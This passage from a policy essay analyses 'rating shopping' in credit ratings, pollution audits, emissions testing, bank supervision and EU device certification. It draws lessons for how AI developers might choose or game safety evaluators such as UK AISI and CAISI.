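If investors can't see which raters an issuer has contacted, an issuer with one high rating has a reason to buy another. A second high rating will raise the price investors pay, and if the second rating is low, the issuer can hide it and publish only the high one. Investors suspect this but can't tell which issuers have done it, so they pay less for every project with only one high rating.

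In one numerical example from the paper, 40% of projects are good and each rating is right 90% of the time. If investors could see whenever an issuer sought a rating, a lone high rating would mean an 86% chance that the project was good. But they can't, and an issuer with one high rating secretly tries for another 68% of the time. As a result, in about 31% of cases where investors see a lone high rating, the issuer is hiding a low one, and the chance that the project is good is only 71%. With two published high ratings, the chance is 98%. Investors lose nothing on average, because they pay a lower price that makes up for the hidden ratings, but some bad projects get funding that they would not get if investors saw everything.

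Scepticism is therefore only a partial defence, because investors who judge issuers correctly on average can still misjudge a particular one. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that bond investors do demand higher yields where shopping has inflated a rating. AI customers have no comparable price to adjust, and a government deciding whether to worry about a model has to judge that model, not the average one.

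Perfectly accurate ratings would end shopping in this model, because a second agency could only repeat the first one's answer. When Sangiorgi and Spatt let each agency choose whether to reveal its contacts, they found that agencies might keep them secret, because an agency could charge more for a rating the issuer was free to hide. An AI institute that charges no fee lacks this motive, but a private evaluator selling confidential tests may have it.

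Because ratings cost money, an issuer has a believable reason for obtaining only one of the two. If ratings were free, everyone would expect the issuer to have obtained both, and a missing one would look bad. A government test may cost a developer no money, but it takes up staff and release time, so the developer can still plausibly say it only had time for one.

Sangiorgi and Spatt concluded that regulators should require issuers to disclose even preliminary ratings. For AI, the equivalent would be a log of every test request. But they also cited earlier work in which a seller may avoid testing altogether if it has to publish the result. In their own model, issuers can't do this because they need a rating to raise money. Most AI developers, however, can release a model without an outside test, and a duty to publish could persuade some of them to skip outside testing.

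### Rejections that nobody sees

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) studied sellers facing certifiers with different standards, such as authors submitting a paper to academic journals. As Bolton and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work, a seller may approach a demanding certifier first if nobody will learn of a rejection, and move to an easier one if rejected. An author, for example, may try a leading journal first and then a lesser one whose readers never hear about the rejection.

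Earlier tests that the developer hasn't disclosed could greatly change what a lenient AI tester's report means. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a strict tester catches 90% of dangerous models, and a lenient one catches 50%. Each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent. If the developer went straight to the lenient tester, a clean report leaves a 5.8% chance that the model is dangerous. If the strict tester had already flagged the model, the chance is 36%, even though the lenient tester's report could be worded identically.

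Making rejections visible would separate these cases, but it could also discourage developers from trying strict testers. A developer unsure of its model might go straight to the lenient tester if others would see that it had failed elsewhere. Secrecy gives it a reason to try the strict tester, which may find a fault that the developer then repairs. This is a serious argument for confidentiality when a tester's main work is helping developers fix models before release, but a weaker one when its reports reassure the public.

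### Sceptical audiences and tougher testers

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives the best theoretical reason to think that choice might not lead to leniency. In the model, the owner of a technology needs users to adopt it and can choose who certifies it. Some certifiers care mainly about users, while others give more weight to the owner's profits and so endorse more readily. Users know which is which. The owner wants the friendliest certifier, but an endorsement from one that approves nearly everything may not persuade anyone. The less attractive the technology already looks to users, the tougher the certifier the owner has to choose.

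An example much simpler than their model shows how this works. A product's quality is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to +10. Buyers buy if the quality they expect plus their first impression of the product is at least zero. A certifier learns the quality and endorses anything above its own threshold.

The owner of a product that makes a worse first impression chooses a tougher certifier. Suppose buyers' first impression of a product is −2. They will buy it if the endorsed products of its kind have an average quality of at least 2. A certifier with a threshold of −6 meets that requirement, so the owner chooses it and wins an endorsement 80% of the time. If the first impression is −6 instead, buyers need an average quality of 6, so the owner has to use a certifier with a threshold of 2 and wins an endorsement only 40% of the time.

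For AI, this means a developer with a poor safety record might need UK AISI's approval, while a trusted rival could satisfy customers with a less demanding evaluator. The developer would then be choosing a strict tester because the public doubted it, so the choice would not be evidence that its model was safer than others.

But scepticism does not lead owners to choose a tester strict enough to protect every buyer. In the example, each owner picks a certifier just strict enough that buyers break even on average. Half of the endorsed products still leave their buyers worse off, whichever of the two certifiers the owner uses.

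The mechanism fails if buyers can't tell a strict tester from a lenient one, since a lenient endorsement is then worth as much as a strict one. It also fails if people would adopt the product without an endorsement. A third problem, particularly relevant to AI, is that the buyer may not be the person harmed. Lerner and Tirole assume that users judge a technology by what it does for them, but a customer who buys an AI model to write software would suffer almost none of the harm if someone else used it to attack a hospital's network. Customers may therefore insist that a model works well but care much less about how strictly it was tested for risks to other people, so governments would have to scrutinise those tests themselves.

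### Reports that developers did not ask for

A developer's choice of tester matters less if testers can publish findings without the developer's consent. Fulghieri and his co-authors (2013) modelled credit rating agencies that publish ratings no issuer requested. By publishing an unfavourable one, an agency shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate ratings, which improves its reputation. Under certain conditions, this leads to stricter ratings overall. Unrequested ratings in the model are fair, but they are lower on average than requested ones because issuers pay for the favourable ratings, so agencies have only unfavourable ones left to publish without a request.

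Wang and Xu found that having more rating agencies increases rating inflation when agencies publish only the ratings issuers request, but can reduce it when agencies may also publish unrequested ratings. An issuer can reject one agency's unfavorable rating, but it cannot stop all the others from publishing theirs.

In AI, anyone with enough money and skill can test a model once it is on sale or the developer has released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that shopped for a clean result before release could then be contradicted. This threat is weaker before release, when only the developer can provide access, and it does not prevent harm that comes before the later test. Outside testers may also be unable to examine the helpful-only version or switch off the safeguards, so they might not find problems that a pre-release tester with full access missed.

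### Tests that developers cannot predict

A developer can also obtain a favourable result by preparing for the test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator that wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society, including some it has never thought of. The developer knows of tasks that the evaluator does not, but it has limited resources and trains its model for whatever the evaluator rewards.

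If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for the list. The researchers proved that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator is unaware of some relevant tasks. They then let the evaluator keep its tasks private and draw one at random. The developer's best response is to prepare for every task the evaluator might hold, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will prepare for tasks that the evaluator could not have set. Society's possible loss shrinks as the developer's expectations get closer to what matters to society.

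This protection wears off as the developer sees more tests. Truong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with

*m* / (*m* + *N*)

where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *N* is the number that exist. Suppose 400 tasks exist and the evaluator uses four in each round. After 10 rounds, the limit has reached 9% of its maximum, and after 100 rounds it has reached 50%. An evaluator using 32 tasks a round would pass 44% after only 10 rounds. Using fewer tasks keeps the test secret for longer, but makes each score less reliable.

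Updating the tasks can counteract the leak. In the model, the evaluator learns from users' complaints and its own audits which tasks it has neglected, and adds more of them. The researchers simulated 200 rounds using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only four of them at first. Society's loss kept growing without updates but rose and then fell with them, and it fell further when the evaluator corrected its gaps faster. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and seldom changing them, which the researchers considered the usual practice for public benchmarks.

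The model has one tester, and the developer cannot refuse its test or look for another. With several testers, a developer could choose the one whose questions it knew best, perhaps after years of working together. Keeping questions private would then be much less effective at preventing preparation for a familiar tester than for a new one. If someone else assigned the tester at random, the developer would have to prepare for all of them.

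Secrecy also conflicts with Lerner and Tirole's mechanism, which works only if the audience knows how strict each tester is. Truong and colleagues acknowledged that private tests can be harder to audit and hold to account. A tester could reduce the conflict by publishing old questions after replacing them. This would let outsiders judge its standards without helping developers prepare for the next test.

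### What decides the outcome

Four variables explain most of the differences between these theoretical models: how sceptical the audience is, whether it can see failed attempts, how much testers differ in strictness, and how often they make the same errors. The effect of each depends on the others. The testers that detect 90%, 80% and 50% of dangerous AI models can illustrate this, assuming their errors are unrelated.

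If attempts are hidden, 64% of dangerous models can get a clean result. Revealing the attempts changes nothing if readers still accept any clean report. If readers reject a developer with a failed attempt on record, the developer has only one try and will use the weakest tester, so 50% pass. If readers also know how strict each tester is and accept only the strictest, 10% pass. Visible attempts and sceptical readers work far better together than separately, but developers can keep choosing the weakest tester unless readers can rank the testers.

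Raising the weakest tester's detection rate from 50% to 80% helps even when readers cannot rank the testers. If failed attempts are visible and count against the developer, the share that passes drops from 50% to 20%. If attempts are hidden, 42.4% still pass, because the developer can keep trying until one tester misses the problem. Making testers equally strict therefore addresses routing but leaves much of the selective disclosure problem.

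The overall effect of shared errors is harder to judge, because they make selective disclosure less useful to developers but also make extra testers less useful to the public. The reason testers agree matters. If they all gain better access and more time, they will agree more often because they all find the fault, but adopting the same questions may lead them to agree because they all miss it. An outsider could not tell from their reports which had happened.

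## Experiments and statistical studies of other industries with several testers

Economists have tested several of these predictions in industries where a factory, a car owner or a bank has some say over who inspects it. Most of the evidence comes from statistical studies that compare places or periods with more and fewer testers, then try to rule out other explanations for the difference. One study was an experiment that changed the rules for a random half of the factories, so it gives the best evidence that how testers are chosen and paid affects what they report.

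### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator.

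The existing rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated the true cost at roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

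The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
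- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% of plants as just within it (75% to 100% of the limit). The re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% just under it. The auditors seem to have reported figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

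Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Auditors under the reform still misreported some readings, putting 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the re-checks found only 14%.

The audit firms' behaviour depended on the rules they worked under, so the result was not simply due to the reform attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one.

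About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports exposed the dirtiest plants to the heaviest penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small breach, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

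The better rules for choosing auditors made audits more truthful but did not lead more plants to have one. In each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted no audit, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but the researchers also saw signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits.

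### Why the experiment cannot isolate one change

Reformed plants got all the changes together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test each change separately. They also argued that some of the changes would have little effect alone.

The experiment did not test what would have happened if the regulator had made only one of the changes, but economic reasoning suggests a plausible problem with each. With random assignment alone, an auditor still earning 24,000 rupees for 40,000 rupees' worth of work would have had to skip measurements. With a higher fee alone, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant in return for future work. With re-checks alone, plants would still have looked for lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business.

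Reported pollution at reformed plants had been falling during the first year, as one would expect if the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, beyond the effect of the other changes. But nobody randomised when the bonus began, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump.

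Re-checks alone may lead to more accurate reports, even when plants still choose and pay their auditors. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client re-checked began to report more accurately at their other old-system plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The benefit estimate depends mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution that they described as far from definitive.

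### Garages that test exhaust emissions

In New York State, car owners choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to find out whether garages with more nearby rivals were more lenient.

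They counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means each extra rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

Dense areas could have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for patterns that only competition for customers would explain. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, so they do not compete for customers. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

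In the most telling comparison, garages with more nearby rivals passed more cars mainly where cheating was easiest. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before a test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has since driven far enough for its computer to detect a fault. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two indicators still reset, while newer cars could have only one, so the older cars were easier to cheat on. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, but the effect was close to zero for the newer ones.

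New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, perhaps because they had to win customers and could not offer a lower price. But a new garage with no rivals nearby had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. By the study's estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals within two blocks.

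The first rival raised pass rates the most, by about three times as much as the average rival, and pass rates kept rising up to about the fifth or sixth. Rivals also seem to have affected strict garages more clearly than lenient ones. Among garages with no neighbour, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. The difference in the most lenient tenth was too small to distinguish from chance. Competition may therefore weaken testing by making strict garages scarcer, which would be hard to notice by looking for a few extremely lenient ones.

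Bennett and colleagues estimated that about 39,000 fewer cars would have passed over the four years if no garage had a competitor within 0.2 miles. They considered this estimate cautious because drivers will travel much further than that for a better result. Nearly two million tests ended in failure over the same period, so local competition accounts for a small share of the outcomes. But a few wrong passes can do a lot of harm, because the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions.

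The garages in the study were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect. They also inferred leniency from pass rates and, unlike the researchers in Gujarat, had no second measurement of each car to show which passes were false.

### Three rating agencies instead of two

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings for decades, and critics often called for more competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. They found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

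The three findings are more persuasive together than separately. If ratings had risen because borrowers had become safer, they should have predicted default about as well as before, and investors' own estimates of risk should have moved with them. Instead, ratings rose while becoming less informative, which looks more like inflation. Becker and Milbourn were careful, however, to say that the decline coincided with competition, and they offered several possible explanations.

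Fitch's effect on ratings is hard to isolate because Fitch did not win its business at random. Suppose it rated many power companies, which are steady borrowers, and few technology companies, which are riskier. Ratings would then be higher where Fitch had a larger market share, even if its presence had not changed any agency's standards. Researchers can adjust for differences between industries that appear in company accounts, but some differences will not appear there.

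Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the analysis with Fitch's market share as the measure of competition. After accounting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings.

Their reply considerably weakens the claim that a third agency made the other two more lenient. It doesn't show that ratings stayed equally accurate, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average, for example if an agency rates some borrowers too high and others too low. It also doesn't show that competition improved ratings, as its advocates had hoped. The evidence on ordinary corporate bonds doesn't settle whether a third agency did any harm.

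### When one rater is softer than the other

Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicted that issuers would gain most from shopping when securities are complex. Corporate bonds are fairly simple, but collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were among the most complex securities. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices called tranches. Holders of the safest tranches get paid first, and before the financial crisis many of those tranches had the top rating, AAA.

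In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tried to distinguish shopping from catering. If issuers were only shopping, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than those with one published AAA rating, because the issuer of a tranche with one rating might have hidden a worse rating from the other agency. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they paid more for tranches with two ratings.

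AAA tranches with ratings from both agencies defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one. An agency also tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported when its competitor was using more lenient assumptions. The agencies' later downgrades reflected these adjustments, which suggests that information missing from the models did not justify them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of a CDO qualifies for an AAA rating under Moody's model and 75% qualifies under S&P's more lenient one. An issuer that wants AAA ratings from both agencies on a 75% tranche needs Moody's to raise its figure by five percentage points. If Moody's refuses, it may lose the business. If it agrees, investors see two agencies endorsing the same tranche and assume that each reached its rating independently. A second tester can therefore reassure investors without having made an independent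 judgement.

This is the most worrying of the rating studies for AI testing. If two testers know each other's standards, both could report clean results because the stricter one relaxed its standards towards the other's. Requiring developers to publish both reports would not expose this, because both would be clean.

The finding is limited because issuers did not choose at random which CDOs to submit to both agencies, and those deals may have been riskier to begin with. In other research on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts, tranches with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded, which fits shopping better than catering. Both practices could have existed in the same market, among different issuers or at different times.

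### A stricter newcomer

A new tester can find customers without catering to them. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied what happened when S&P began to rate insurance companies, a market that one agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. They worked out in theory how an entrant could compete with an established agency, then compared the prediction with S&P's behaviour.

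In their explanation, a rating agency sorts companies into a small number of grades. Suppose an agency gives an A to every insurer with a chance of default between 0.5% and 1.5%. An insurer at 0.6% gets the same grade as one at 1.4%, and customers can't tell them apart. A new agency can offer an A that requires a chance of default below 1%. The safer insurers in the old grade will pay for it because it separates them from the others.

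In the researchers' model, the entrant sets tougher standards than the incumbent and attracts the better-than-average companies within each of the incumbent's grades. As the model predicts, S&P demanded more than the incumbent, A.M. Best, for a similar grade, and the insurers that sought S&P's rating tended to be the stronger ones in their A.M. Best category. S&P's ratings gave the public information that A.M. Best's had not.

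Similarly, an AI developer whose model has unusually strong safeguards might seek out a demanding tester to distinguish itself from rivals that had passed only an easier test. In Lerner and Tirole's theory, owners also move towards tougher certifiers, but they do so because sceptical users push them to, not because they want to stand out.

As in that theory, the audience must be able to tell strict testers from lenient ones and care about the difference. Insurance customers have more reason to care than most customers of an AI developer. The strict tester would also attract the developers that least needed testing. An insurer with a weak balance sheet could keep its old rating, and a developer with a dangerous model could likewise avoid the strict tester.

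### Government supervisors of the same bank

Rating agencies, auditors and garages earn money from the people they test or from their repeat business. Bank supervisors in the United States are more like government AI institutes because they are public bodies with legal mandates, though fees from banks pay for some of them.

A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. For many of these banks, the two take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank has no say over whose turn it is. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (most troubled).

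*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how strict federal and state supervisors are when they take turns examining the same banks. Because the banks are the same, a difference in ratings that recurs with every change of examiner has to come mainly from the examiners rather than from state supervisors having healthier banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when the federal supervisor was in charge.

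The leniency seems to have done harm. Banks were more likely to fail and less likely to repay government assistance where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers attributed the difference in leniency to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

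Banks could not choose their examiner for each visit because the two supervisors rotated, yet the supervisors still disagreed. The study is therefore strong evidence that testers differ predictably, which is one condition for shopping, but it is not evidence that banks shopped. It also does not establish how strict an ideal supervisor would be, because one that is too harsh can do harm by cutting off sound lending.

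A bank can permanently change its supervisor by converting to a different kind of charter, for example from a state charter to a national one. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did this shortly before the financial crisis by converting from a national bank to a federal savings bank. The statistical evidence on such switches is mixed.

Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, examined whether competition among American bank supervisors led to a race to the bottom, and found mostly benefits. Banks tended to earn higher returns after switching supervisors, and there were no clear signs that they had switched to a laxer one to take more risk. Supervisors may specialise, so a bank whose business has changed can do better under one that understands the new business. An AI developer might similarly choose the tester that knows most about deception.

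*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks that switched supervisors received better ratings than similar banks the new supervisor already oversaw. They also failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This suggests that supervisors were generous to newcomers and that some banks switched to take advantage of it. If the banks had simply moved to a supervisor that understood them better, they should have failed about as often as other banks with the same rating.

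The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Rosen mainly examined how banks performed, while Rezende examined whether their ratings were deserved. A switch could help a bank's business and still leave it with a better rating than it deserves. Neither Rosen nor Rezende could assign banks to switch at random. A bank that expects trouble or plans to grow may switch for that reason, and then perform differently from other banks whatever its new supervisor does.

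### Comparing choice, payment and re-checks

No study separately varies who chooses the tester, who pays it, and whether anyone re-checks its work. Comparisons between industries can still suggest which of these matters most, although the industries differ in many other ways.

Fixing the price of a test was not enough to make New York's garages strict. The state sets the fee, so a lenient garage earns no more per test than a strict one. But Bennett and colleagues found that owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The garage could then lose their servicing and repair work as well as the $11 or $27 test fee, and the paper cites an estimate that this work comes to more than $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. A fixed fee protects a tester's independence only if the fee is most of what the tester could lose by failing a customer.

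The most consistent evidence is against letting those being tested choose their tester. In New York, competition between testers made a difference only for customers who could easily go elsewhere. In Gujarat, the large improvement came under a reform that stopped plants from choosing their testers, though other changes accompanied it. Removing the choice also prevents a bank from picking the more lenient examiner for a particular visit, but the evidence from bank supervision shows that it does not make examiners equally strict.

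Whether re-checks work probably depends on how often they happen and what consequences they have. In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits of garages, or about one for every thousand tests in an average year of the study. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Audits this rare did not stop garages from responding to competition. In Gujarat, the colleges re-checked one reading in five, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended on the result. These re-checks may have contributed a lot to the fall in false reports, but the size of their effect is unknown.

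| Study | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, old system | Plant | Plant | Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit |
| Duflo and colleagues, reform | Researchers, at random | Central fund | False reports fell by about 80% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Car owner | Car owner, at a fixed price | Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 points |
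| Becker and Milbourn | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Ratings rose and became less accurate as Fitch grew |
| Bae and colleagues | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | No relation between Fitch's share and ratings |
| Griffin and colleagues | CDO issuer | CDO issuer | Agencies moved towards a more lenient rival |
| Doherty and colleagues | Insurer | Insurer | The new agency set stricter standards |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Fixed rotation | Public agencies, partly from bank fees | Federal examiners downgraded almost twice as often |
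| Rosen | Bank, by changing charter | Public agencies, partly from bank fees | Mostly benefits from competition |
| Rezende | Bank, by changing charter | Public agencies, partly from bank fees | Switching banks got better ratings but failed more often |

### What carries over to government AI institutes

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI regardless of what they find, so the results about rating fees apply more directly to private evaluators whose customers are developers. But a publicly funded institute is in roughly the same position as a New York garage that charges a fixed price per test. Its income from each test is safe, but it could lose access to the next model, which is more valuable, if the developer doesn't come back, just as the garage could lose repair work if a driver doesn't.

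The comparison is imperfect because a garage that loses enough customers will close, whereas an institute without access can still test released models, do research and pay its staff. Still, an official may find it hard to defend the budget of a testing institute that developers have stopped using, so the pressure to stay on good terms with developers could be weaker than in New York but still present.

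The findings on bank supervisors apply best to AI testing, because supervisors can differ in strictness even without charging fees or competing for customers. State and federal examiners applied identical rules and still reached different ratings. AI institutes do not have identical rules, and their budgets, legal mandates and national interests differ widely, so they are unlikely to be equally strict. Nobody has measured the differences, partly because developers decide which institute sees which model. If one institute mostly receives weaker models, its clean results are little evidence of its standards. Rotating models among institutes, as banks rotate between state and federal examiners, would allow a comparison, though slowly, since each new model differs from the last and there are far fewer frontier models than banks.

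Rezende's finding applies less fully to AI testing, because a developer can leave an institute without moving to another, while a bank that leaves one supervisor must accept another. Still, an institute could welcome a new developer as warmly as a bank supervisor welcomes a new bank, because access to a major developer's models would add to the institute's standing.

New institutes may not behave like the new garages, which had to build a customer base quickly or go out of business. Public funding gives an institute more time. An institute that wants a reputation for finding faults has reason to copy S&P and set stricter standards, but one that still needs a developer to grant it access can start sooner by offering easy terms.

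The Gujarat reform would be difficult to copy in full. Institutes already have central funding, which was one part of the reform, but random assignment worked because plants were legally required to submit an audit and had to use the auditor they were given. A developer under a voluntary agreement could refuse the assigned institute and release its model anyway. Re-checks would be easier to arrange, because a second institute could repeat a sample of the first one's tests and could run some of them on the public version of a model after release without anyone's permission.

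Re-checking an AI test would also reveal less than re-checking a chimney's emissions. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same methods as the auditors, so a large discrepancy usually meant the auditor had reported a false figure. A lenient AI tester may have accepted a narrow scope or a short deadline, and a second team that repeats the same tests under the same limits will get the same answer. The re-checkers would need better access or more time than the original testers had to catch this leniency.

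Accurate reports may change little if developers face no consequences for bad ones. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they risked losing their electricity, while plants with smaller breaches mostly did not. UK AISI and CAISI cannot order a developer to delay a release. More truthful reports from them would still help governments prepare for a dangerous model, but the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to expect that developers would respond by making their models safer unless customers, investors or officials penalized those that did not.

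## Case histories: how other industries found and restricted shopping

Device makers in the EU, American banks, shipowners and medical researchers have all had some choice over who examines them. In each industry, critics said some applicants used that choice to find a lenient examiner, and regulators or examiners then wrote or considered new rules. These histories show how applicants switched examiners and which switches the later rules would have stopped.

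### Certifiers of medical devices

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assesses whether a company may sell a medical device. Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, contrasts this with the European system, in which certifiers called notified bodies assess hip replacements and other risky devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and can sell the device throughout the EU with one certificate.

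In 2012, the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested Europe's medical device certifiers, known as notified bodies, with a fictitious hip implant. Over ten months, journalists set up a fake company and sought approval for a metal-on-metal hip, according to EPHA, a European public health alliance. They modelled it on an implant that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that undercover reporters presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The reporters concluded that some of the certifiers cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients. Their search also led to an office block in Seoul, where an organisation offered to certify products for European patients, according to Cohen's *Manufacturers offered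 helping hand with EU approval* (2012).

The investigation is good evidence of catering, since certifiers courted a customer whose product was dangerous. It is weaker evidence of shopping, because only journalists did the shopping. The reporters did not approach a random sample of the EU's 78 notified bodies at the time, so the results cannot show what share were lenient.

The European Commission had proposed stricter rules a month before the story appeared, and they became law as *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Article 53 restricts shopping. A manufacturer may still apply to any notified body qualified for its type of device, but it may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must tell all the others (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). A manufacturer that applies elsewhere must also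 declare earlier withdrawals and refusals.

Without the duty to report withdrawals, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw its application, apply to another certifier and truthfully say that nobody had ever refused its device. In the theory of credit ratings, shopping persists when investors cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted. Article 53 makes a manufacturer's earlier applications visible to the next certifier, though not necessarily to surgeons and patients.

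These duties begin only when a manufacturer lodges an application, so they would not have applied to the reporters' requests for quotations in 2012. A manufacturer could still approach several certifiers informally, apply to the most accommodating one and have no failed attempt to declare. Article 53 therefore restricts repeated attempts more than routing. For some high-risk implants, the regulation also requires an expert panel, which the manufacturer does not choose, to review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

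It is unknown whether Article 53 has reduced shopping, and it is hard to tell because the regulation tightened many other requirements when it took effect in May 2021, including those for certifiers. Very few notified bodies qualified at first, which threatened the supply of some devices, according to a Commission proposal sent to the Council of the EU. The number had since risen to 51. A manufacturer that has to wait for any certifier with a free slot cannot shop around, so a fall in shopping after 2021 might reflect the shortage rather than the disclosure rule.

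### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide changed federal supervisors when it changed its charter, the licence under which a bank operates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, while the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, savings banks that specialised in mortgages.

The company announced in November 2006 that it would move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. It said it wanted one main regulator instead of two, and that OTS's focus on housing suited its business. Outsiders quoted in American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) gave as another reason the guidelines on unconventional mortgages that the federal agencies had jointly issued six weeks earlier. The industry expected OTS to apply them with more restraint than the other agencies would. One thrift executive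 called OTS "a little more relaxed", though he also thought its staff understood these loans better.

OTS had financial reasons to want Countrywide. It was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other regulators for the largest ones, as UPI (2008) reported. Fees from one thrift, Washington Mutual, made up 12% to 15% of the OTS budget, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. OTS was also losing customers. Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets out of thrift charters that year, and Countrywide would replace about half of that.

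The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved the move in March 2007, three months after Countrywide applied. The agency had consulted the OCC and the Federal Reserve and imposed numerous conditions, according to its *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). An OTS official later said the agency had warned Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

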